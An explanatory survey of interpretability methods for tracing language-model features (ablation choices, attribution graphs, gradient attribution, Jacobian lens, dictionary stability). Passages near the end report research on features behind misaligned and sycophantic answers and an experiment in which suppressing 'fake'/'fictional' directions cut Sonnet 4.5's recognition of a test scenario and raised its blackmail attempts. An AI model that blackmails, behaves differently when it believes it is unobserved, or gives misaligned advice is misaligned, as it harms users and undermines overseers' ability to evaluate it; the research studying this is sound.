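Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They removed one feature at a time from the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using up to 64 prompts on which it was active. For each prompt, they recorded the change in all the logits as a vector, then compared the vectors from different prompts by cosine. An average near 1 means the feature has a consistent effect. If removing it lowers only "apple" on one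 prompt and only "car" on another, the cosine between those two vectors is 0.

They compared features from two sources. The first group was active in tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a random word, applying a made-up rule or translating. The second was involved in recalling which country a city is in. The table combines results from three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each:

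| | Prompt-dependent tasks | City and country facts |
|---|---|---|
| Features analysed | 239 | 10,632 |
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| No shape that the method could identify | 159 | 5,960 |

The first column counts a feature once for each task it was selected for. Many of the remaining features had effects spread over many directions. The factual features' effects were less spread out. Depending on the dictionary, 14% to 36% of these features had effects that varied along only a few directions, though rarely along just one.

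An inconsistent effect can still be strong. In one dictionary, nine features were active on nearly every example of a task that requires matching words to labels. Removing all nine reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average over 20 random selections. The nine features clearly matter to the task, but no fixed list of promoted tokens could describe what they do, because the right answer changes with the prompt.

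This also affects how to average results. Suppose a feature helps to copy words, and removing it lowers the correct token's logit by 2 on each of 100 prompts with 100 different answers. Averaged across the prompts, the effect on any one token is only −0.02, while the effect on each prompt's own correct answer is −2.

Hoang and colleagues studied one layer of one model with highly structured prompts, and their categories depend on the cutoffs they chose. That layer, layer 12, is near the middle of the model, so many later layers can alter a feature's effect. Features closer to the output probably behave more consistently.

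### What to replace the feature with

"Removing" a feature means giving it another value, and the choice can change the result.

Zero ablation is the simplest intervention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most components, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. Zero is less arbitrary for a sparse feature, which is already at zero on most tokens.

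Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference texts, which keeps the later layers closer to the states they normally receive than zero ablation does. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both and found zero ablation so disruptive that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. For a rare feature, the two methods are nearly the same. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens with an average activation of 5, its overall mean is 0.05, which is close to zero. The methods can differ much more for a feature that fires on half of all tokens.

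Patching replaces a feature's value with its value from another prompt, and is also called resample ablation when that prompt is a random text. It keeps the feature within its natural range, but the result depends on which prompt supplies the value, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements. A matched prompt that differs in one fact gives a more specific test than a random one, because it changes only what the feature encodes about that fact.

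*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduced a fourth option, which is to train a constant replacement that does the least possible damage. Any remaining loss therefore can't come from a badly chosen constant. This method requires an extra round of training for each component.

Ahmad and colleagues put these choices on one scale, using the same λ as before. If a is the normal activation, v the replacement and m the midpoint between the activations on the two matched prompts, then:

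λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = −2, well past the partner's value at λ = −1. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives λ = +2, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove. For a sparse feature with activations of 6 and 0, zero ablation on the first prompt gives λ = −1, which is the same as patching in the partner's value.

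The choice of ablation method also affects the normalization. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most, and found that resample ablation lowered σ in 91% of cases, mean ablation in 99% and zero ablation in 100%. For a head in the last layer of the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's contribution was positive. There were no later layers to affect the logit, so the change in σ must have caused the increase.

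### Running the test

1. Choose prompts on which the feature is active and the right answers differ. Include some where its promoted tokens would be wrong.
2. Compute the feature's contribution to the same logit difference that the ablation will measure.
3. Ablate the feature with the outputs of all later attention and MLP layers frozen at their normal values. The result should match the direct effect with σ recomputed. If it doesn't, the intervention is probably in the wrong place.
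4. Ablate it again with the later layers free to respond. This gives the total effect.
5. Repeat with a second replacement value and with matched control features.
6. Report the spread across prompts as well as the average.

The third step catches an error that can be surprisingly serious. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a correct ablation with a natural-looking one from existing code that intervened at a different point in the layer. Both were supposed to remove the same heads from the same model, but their results had a correlation of 0.06, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

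The dictionary's reconstruction error can cause a similar problem. If a researcher replaces the residual stream with the dictionary's version of it, minus one feature, the output changes both because the feature is missing and because the reconstruction is imperfect. Hoang and colleagues avoided this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without. In their accuracy tests, they instead added the original error back after removing the features.

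Logit differences and log probabilities measure the effect better than accuracy, because they register changes that accuracy misses. A feature can considerably lower the probability of the right answer without changing which token ranks first, and accuracy can't fall any further on a task the model already fails.

Controls should match the feature in everything except the property of interest. Liu and Deng did not match their controls on activation, but Gong, Lu and colleagues were stricter. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the copying heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. They then scored how well removing each set of heads exposed the known backups, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. The copying heads scored 0.94 and the matched sets averaged 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads and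 not to damage in general.

Checking whether the components with large contributions also have large effects is more informative than correlating two rankings of every component. The ranking in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* had a correlation of only 0.39 with exact patching, partly because about 900 of the 1,024 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

The table shows how to read each result:

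| Contribution | Total effect | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large, same sign | The feature matters, and much of its effect may be direct | See whether the contribution changes with the right answer |
| Large | Small | Erasure, an opposing component, a backup or a change in σ | Compare later components' contributions before and after the ablation |
| Small | Large | The feature acts through later layers or σ, or the replacement value disrupted the model | Try another replacement value, then freeze later layers one at a time |
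| Small | Small | The feature is irrelevant on these prompts, or it is a dormant backup | Ablate it again after removing the main contributors |
| Either | Opposite sign | Later components overcompensate, or the feature's indirect effect opposes its direct one | Look at individual prompts, because an average may mix both |

Gong, Lu and colleagues address the fourth row by measuring how much a component's ablation effect grows after the main contributors are removed. They prove that a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model cannot always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the Mary-and-John task, their score identified the known backups with an accuracy of 0.94 on the same scale, compared with 0.67 for the best score based on the intact model. Their method needs an initial list of main contributors, which direct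 logit attribution can supply.

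## Following effects that pass through later layers

Ablation measures a feature's total effect, but it takes a separate run for each feature and doesn't show which later components carried the effect. For features in early and middle layers, whose effects may be mostly indirect, researchers also use methods that estimate how a feature's output changes later layers. Each method either holds part of the model fixed or treats it as linear, which introduces errors.

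The methods share one piece of mathematics. Adding a small vector v to the residual stream at one layer changes the final state by approximately Jv. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the slope of every entry of the final state with respect to every entry of the earlier one. Leaving the normalization scale aside, a feature's estimated effect on the logit of token t is then:

fᵢ × (wₜ · J dᵢ)

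Direct logit attribution is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, a feature's decoder vector dᵢ is (1, 0), and the unembedding vector of "Paris" is (0, 1). The feature's direct score for "Paris" is 0. If the later layers add 2 units on the second axis for each unit on the first, J dᵢ is (1, 2) and the score is 2.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph divides an indirect effect into steps from one feature to the next. *Circuit Tracing* builds such graphs with a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLPs. Each node is an active feature at one token position, the embedding of an input token, a reconstruction error, or the logit of a possible next token. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is:

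edge = fₛ × (eₜ · J dₛ)

The vector eₜ is the target feature's encoder vector, which determines what activates the feature. If the target is a logit, eₜ is the unembedding vector instead. A cross-layer feature has several decoder vectors, so its edge is a sum with one term for each layer it writes to before the target.

To compute J, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales at their values from the actual run and block every path through an MLP. Effects can then travel only through the residual stream and the copying done by attention heads. An edge can therefore run from one word to another, but anything an MLP computes along the way appears as a separate node.

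For example, suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 3 and the decoder vector (2, 0). An attention head copies this vector to the last position at half strength, giving (1, 0). If the target feature's encoder vector is (2, 1), the dot product is 2 and the edge is 3 × 2 = 6. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation function. If the target's other inputs total −4, that value is 6 − 4 = 2. Without the "Digital" feature it would be −4, and the target's activation would fall from 2 to 0, a drop of 2 even though the edge is 6.

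Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They make the sums exact, but a path traced back to one stops there. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features.

The clearest example in the 18-layer model is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" are active at those words. Attention heads copy their output to the last position, where it activates features that each promote one letter in a particular place, such as an A in the middle. These activate a group of "say DA_" features and then a group of "say DAG" features, which raises the logit of "DAG".

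Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the logit, through attention heads alone. But most of the effect of the "Analytics" features passes through the letter features in layer 13 and later. Direct logit attribution at the last position would credit "say DAG" and would not show where the letters came from.

The researchers tested the graph by setting each group of features to the negative of its normal activations. Negating a word's features suppressed the matching letter features, and both "Digital" and "Analytics" affected "say DA_". Part of the agreement between the graph and these results was almost guaranteed, because the graph's edges and the intervention rely on the same frozen weights. The informative results are those two or more steps away, such as a change in "say DAG" after an intervention on a word.

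### Pruning a graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers calculate each node's influence on the output over all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that each edge becomes a share. With A as the matrix of shares, the influence matrix is:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths with two steps, and so on. Suppose the logit gets 75% of its input from "say DAG" and 25% directly from "Digital", while "say DAG" gets half its input from "Digital" and half from "Analytics". The influence of "Digital" is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. "Analytics" has no direct edge to the logit, but its influence is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

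Default pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what is left. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. For another acronym prompt, the pruned graph had 55 nodes, compared with 236 at a threshold of 95%.

Influence has no sign because the calculation uses absolute values. A feature that raises a logit by 3 along one path and lowers it by 3 along another ranks highly even though its net effect is zero. Influence is therefore useful for choosing which nodes to inspect, but it describes their effects poorly.

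### How faithful the graphs are

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. When the researchers ran the model with these features in place of its MLPs, its top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

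For a graph of one prompt, the researchers add the reconstruction errors back in, so the output matches the original model's exactly. But the features could still produce that output through different steps from the model's own. To check, the researchers disturbed a feature in both the original model and the feature-based version. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and they differed considerably more over further layers. Long chains in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones.

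Indirect paths add information about a feature's effect on the output. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Influence over all paths predicted the size of the change best, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then by the feature's activation. For pairs of features, the influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the second's activation.

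Cross-layer transcoders make paths shorter. On a prompt about capitals, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the original model relies on that loop, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

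The most serious omission is why attention heads attend where they do. With the attention patterns frozen, a graph shows only what a head copied. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, in which a head finds that name because it follows an earlier "Aunt".

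In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph attributed the answer "B" to features that fire on text after "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. With further interventions, the researchers found three crucial features that mark a correct answer, probably acting by directing attention. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. Frozen attention may also explain why "National" had so little influence in the acronym example. The usual intervention tests would not reveal the problem, because they hold attention fixed too.

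### Activation times gradient

A cheaper method gives one number per feature and does not trace the route. If S is the score to explain, the attribution is the feature's activation times the gradient, which is the slope of S with respect to that activation:

attribution = fᵢ × ∂S/∂fᵢ

One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every feature at once. In its plain form, this method freezes nothing, so attention and normalization can both respond, but only to an infinitesimal change in the feature.

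That restriction causes errors wherever the model's response is curved. Suppose a later component adds 4 × sigmoid(f) to the score, where f is the feature's activation and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. At an activation of 6, the component adds 3.99. Removing the feature would reduce this to 2, a loss of 1.99. Activation times gradient estimates the loss at only 0.06, because the curve is almost flat at 6.

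Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between a baseline and the actual activation. With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate in this example is 1.69. This takes ten backward passes, and the estimate can still be poor. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the method is noisy in deep models and needs a lot of compute to be accurate.

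They use RelP, an alternative that needs one backward pass. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the current prompt. Like an attribution graph, it freezes attention patterns and normalization scales. SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLPs, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, and RelP freezes this factor too. At an input of about −1.28, SiLU's output is −0.28 but its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives the input no credit. Freezing the factor at 0.22 makes the slope 0.22, so the input gets credit for the full −0.28.

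Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of numbers. Multiplying 3 by 4 gives 12, but attribution with ordinary gradients assigns 12 to each number, for a total of 24. RelP halves both attributions, so they add up to the actual output.

Arora and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that require a singular or plural verb. They ranked components by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences. In the original model, they then replaced all but the highest-ranked components with their averages and measured how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms remained. With RelP, keeping about 200 MLP neurons preserved almost all of the difference, and replacing only those neurons with their averages removed almost all of it.

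This result weakens one argument for dictionaries, that they allow smaller explanations. With integrated gradients, explanations made of neurons needed somewhat more components than those made of sparse autoencoder features, but RelP closed that gap. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error and the need to train a dictionary. However, a small set of neurons can still be hard to interpret, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The main tests cover one grammatical task, and RelP did not improve the results for autoencoders on the residual stream.

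### Finding the features behind misaligned answers

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used gradient attribution to search a much larger set of candidates. Their dictionaries typically have 2 million features, too many to test one by one. They studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned on other subjects too.

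They sampled 35 pairs of answers from the model, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. For each feature and each token of the prompt, they estimated how much the feature increased an answer's probability:

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the model's state at a middle layer, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss. The loss is lower when the answer is more likely. The second factor measures how much further the state points along the feature's decoder vector than average. A feature scores highly if it is more present than usual and more of it would make the answer more likely.

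Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged δ over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the value for the acceptable answer from the value for the misaligned one, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences. The subtraction removes whatever made both answers likely, such as the topic. For comparison, they chose another 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

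They then amplified or suppressed each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Both results held in a second study of 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately.

This is good evidence that attribution is useful for choosing candidates, but weaker evidence about why. The attribution method compared two answers from one model to the same prompt, while the activation method compared two models, so some of attribution's advantage may come from the closer match between the answers. The formula also uses the state's projection onto the decoder vector, not the encoder, so a feature that did not fire can score highly if it points in a similar direction to one that did.

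The same feature came first in both studies and had the strongest steering effect in both. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its promoted tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and GPT-5 described its top-activating texts as long political arguments. A researcher looking for the cause of bad health advice would not have picked this feature from either description. Amplifying it produced aggressive and often violent rhetoric, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

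### The Jacobian lens

Gradient attribution depends on one prompt and one score, while the Jacobian lens measures which tokens a state or feature tends to make the model output across many contexts. It ranks these tokens in a list much like a promoted-token list. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

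The lens is an average of the Jacobians described above. For each layer, the researchers ran 1,000 passages of 128 tokens through the model. They computed how a small change in the state at each position affects the final state at that position and at every later one. Averaging over positions and passages gives one matrix J for the layer. To read a state h, they multiply it by J, normalize the result and apply the unembedding:

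lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J h))

U is the unembedding matrix. If J is the identity, this is the logit lens. The researchers stopped one layer short of the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

The formula also works for a feature. Replacing the feature's decoder vector dᵢ with J dᵢ before taking the dot products gives a list of promoted tokens that accounts for the average effect of later layers. The list covers tokens that the feature makes more likely either next or later in the text.

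Gurnee and colleagues read 1 million autoencoder features at the middle of the model in this way. They measured how concentrated each list was with excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), which is 0 for a normal distribution. A feature for numerical limits scored 20.9, and its top tokens were "limit" in several spellings and languages. It fired on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write "limit". A feature for the variable in a countdown loop scored 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to loops.

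Most features had low scores. Even at the best depth, only about 15% of the features in the dictionary had clearly concentrated lists, not counting those that only predict the next token. So an incoherent list from the Jacobian lens is no better evidence that a feature is useless than one from the plain unembedding.

Averaging causes some of these failures, because a feature whose effect changes with the prompt can matter a lot and still not show up in the lens. Activation times gradient would detect it, because it uses the gradient computed on the specific prompt.

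### Where the lenses agree and disagree

The tuned lens is the older way to correct for later layers. It trains a linear map and a fixed offset at each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens throughout Sonnet 4.5, giving depth as a percentage of the model's layers:

| Depth | What the readouts showed |
|---|---|
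| 0–33% | All three were mostly noise, and their top tokens almost never agreed |
| 38–58% | The Jacobian lens began to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed |
| 62–92% | The logit lens came to agree with the Jacobian lens, while the tuned lens differed from both |
| Last few layers | All three showed the next token |

On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens produced meaningless fragments until 58% of the way through the layers, then showed "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through onward.

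The tuned lens gives the answer early because it learns from correlations. If an early state makes "red" a good guess, the lens can output "red" before the model has computed it. In the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its learned offset, which is the same for every input and so reflects what text is usually like.

The researchers also built six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six, and the tuned lens did worst. On prompts that required two steps of reasoning, removing a Jacobian lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's actual next token. A lens should therefore be judged by how well it suits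 the task, and for tracing a feature's influence, finding the intermediate concept matters more than predicting the next token.

A lens fitted on only 10 passages beat both other lenses, and adding the remaining 990 improved it only modestly. Restricting the kind of text didn't meaningfully improve it either, although He and colleagues compared English and Chinese lenses and found that the language of the passages can change the top tokens.

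Readouts from the first third of the layers may be noisy because early states contain little that the model could express in words, or because they contain it in a form that an average over so many later layers cannot recover. Comparing the lenses cannot show which explanation is right, so a meaningless readout from an early layer is not evidence that a concept is absent.

The lens can show only single tokens, so it showed "black" where the model was considering blackmail. The researchers built a variant with a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, including words with several tokens, and it did show "blackmail". But each vector takes a few hundred runs of the model to compute, and the variant sometimes jumped to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

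An outside researcher whom Anthropic asked to review the work found the evidence for stored intermediate concepts strong but had reservations about the lens. An average Jacobian gives only a noisy version of each concept's direction, so the lens will miss some concepts and show others that are absent. It can show which concepts a state contains, but not how the model computed them. The reviewer also noted that much of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. Versions restricted to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens on the tests.

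The reviewer was most doubtful about experiments in which the model writes long answers after an intervention. In one, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 faced an invented scenario with an opportunity for blackmail. The share of answers that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Removing the directions may have stopped the model from recognizing that it was being tested, or it may only have stopped the model from writing those words, which would change the reasoning that followed. The reviewer considers the lens useful for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them.

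### Would another training run give the same graph?

An attribution graph depends on a dictionary, and retraining it gives different features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, traces much of the resulting instability to features that barely fire or narrowly fail to fire.

Li studied TopK autoencoders, which give every feature a score and keep only the k highest. The public ones for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features, and the top three scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation falls from 3 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that the second feature's activation falls by 0.2.

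Such swaps are common. In five public pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations. For one Pythia-70M pair, the median error of the standard graph's prediction was 74% as large as the true change. Selecting the top features again after applying the predicted scores reduced the median error to 12%.

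But the corrected graph, which predicted activations better, predicted the output worse. Li inserted both sets of predicted activations into the model and measured the logit difference between singular and plural verbs. The average error in this difference was 0.146 with the standard graph and 0.285 with the corrected one, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. When features swap places, the dictionary's reconstruction error also changes and cancels much of the swap. The corrected graph included the swap but not the cancellation. Many of the changes it predicted well were in how the dictionary represented the model's state and had little effect on the output.

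The same borderline features cause disagreement between training runs. Li trained six pairs of autoencoders from different random starts and tried to rebuild each run's graph from another's by writing each feature as a combination of the other run's features. This recovered 85% of the graph on the first run's active features, measured by squared edge weights. The figure fell to 47% when the second run's graph included only the features active in that run. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%.

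The two runs therefore contained much of the same information, divided differently among their features. Matching features one to one recovered 22% of the whole graph, while matching combinations of features recovered 57%. An effect attributed to one feature in the first run may be split among several features in the second, or attributed to a neighbouring feature.

These results come from models with at most 160 million parameters and from autoencoders with a strict limit on active features. In an autoencoder without such a limit, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change, because activations there rise continuously from zero. It is unknown how much of the instability carries over to cross-layer transcoders in large models.

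Credit for the same output can also go to different features on different prompts. *Circuit Tracing* constructs twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and finds no feature that is active on all of them. To address this, it groups features with similar roles by hand, as in the "say DAG" group. Group totals are probably more stable than the contributions of single features, but whoever chooses the groups may favour the explanation they expect.

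### Choosing a method by depth and cost

The depths in this table come from Sonnet 4.5 and may differ in other models:

| Feature's position and the question | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last few layers | Direct logit attribution | One run, then one dot product per feature and token |
| Middle layers: what does the feature usually lead to? | Jacobian lens | For each passage, one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream; almost nothing per feature afterwards |
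| Any layer: which of many features matter on this prompt? | Activation times gradient, preferably RelP | One run and one backward pass, or about ten with integrated gradients |
| Any layer: which route does the effect take? | Attribution graph | A trained transcoder, then one backward pass per feature traced |
| First third: does the feature matter at all? | Gradient attribution, then ablation | One further run per feature tested |

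For a model with 2,304 dimensions, fitting a Jacobian lens on 10 passages takes about 23,000 backward passes, which software can run in batches. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre processor, for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for the 9B model. With 88 active features per position, as in the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, a complete graph of a 20-token prompt then takes about 1,760 backward passes. Tracing only the most influential features takes far fewer.

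A sensible order is to rank features with one backward pass, ablate the top few, and build a graph only if the effect's path through later layers matters. If the answer depends on where the model attends, methods that freeze attention won't explain it, so the next experiment should change the attention pattern.
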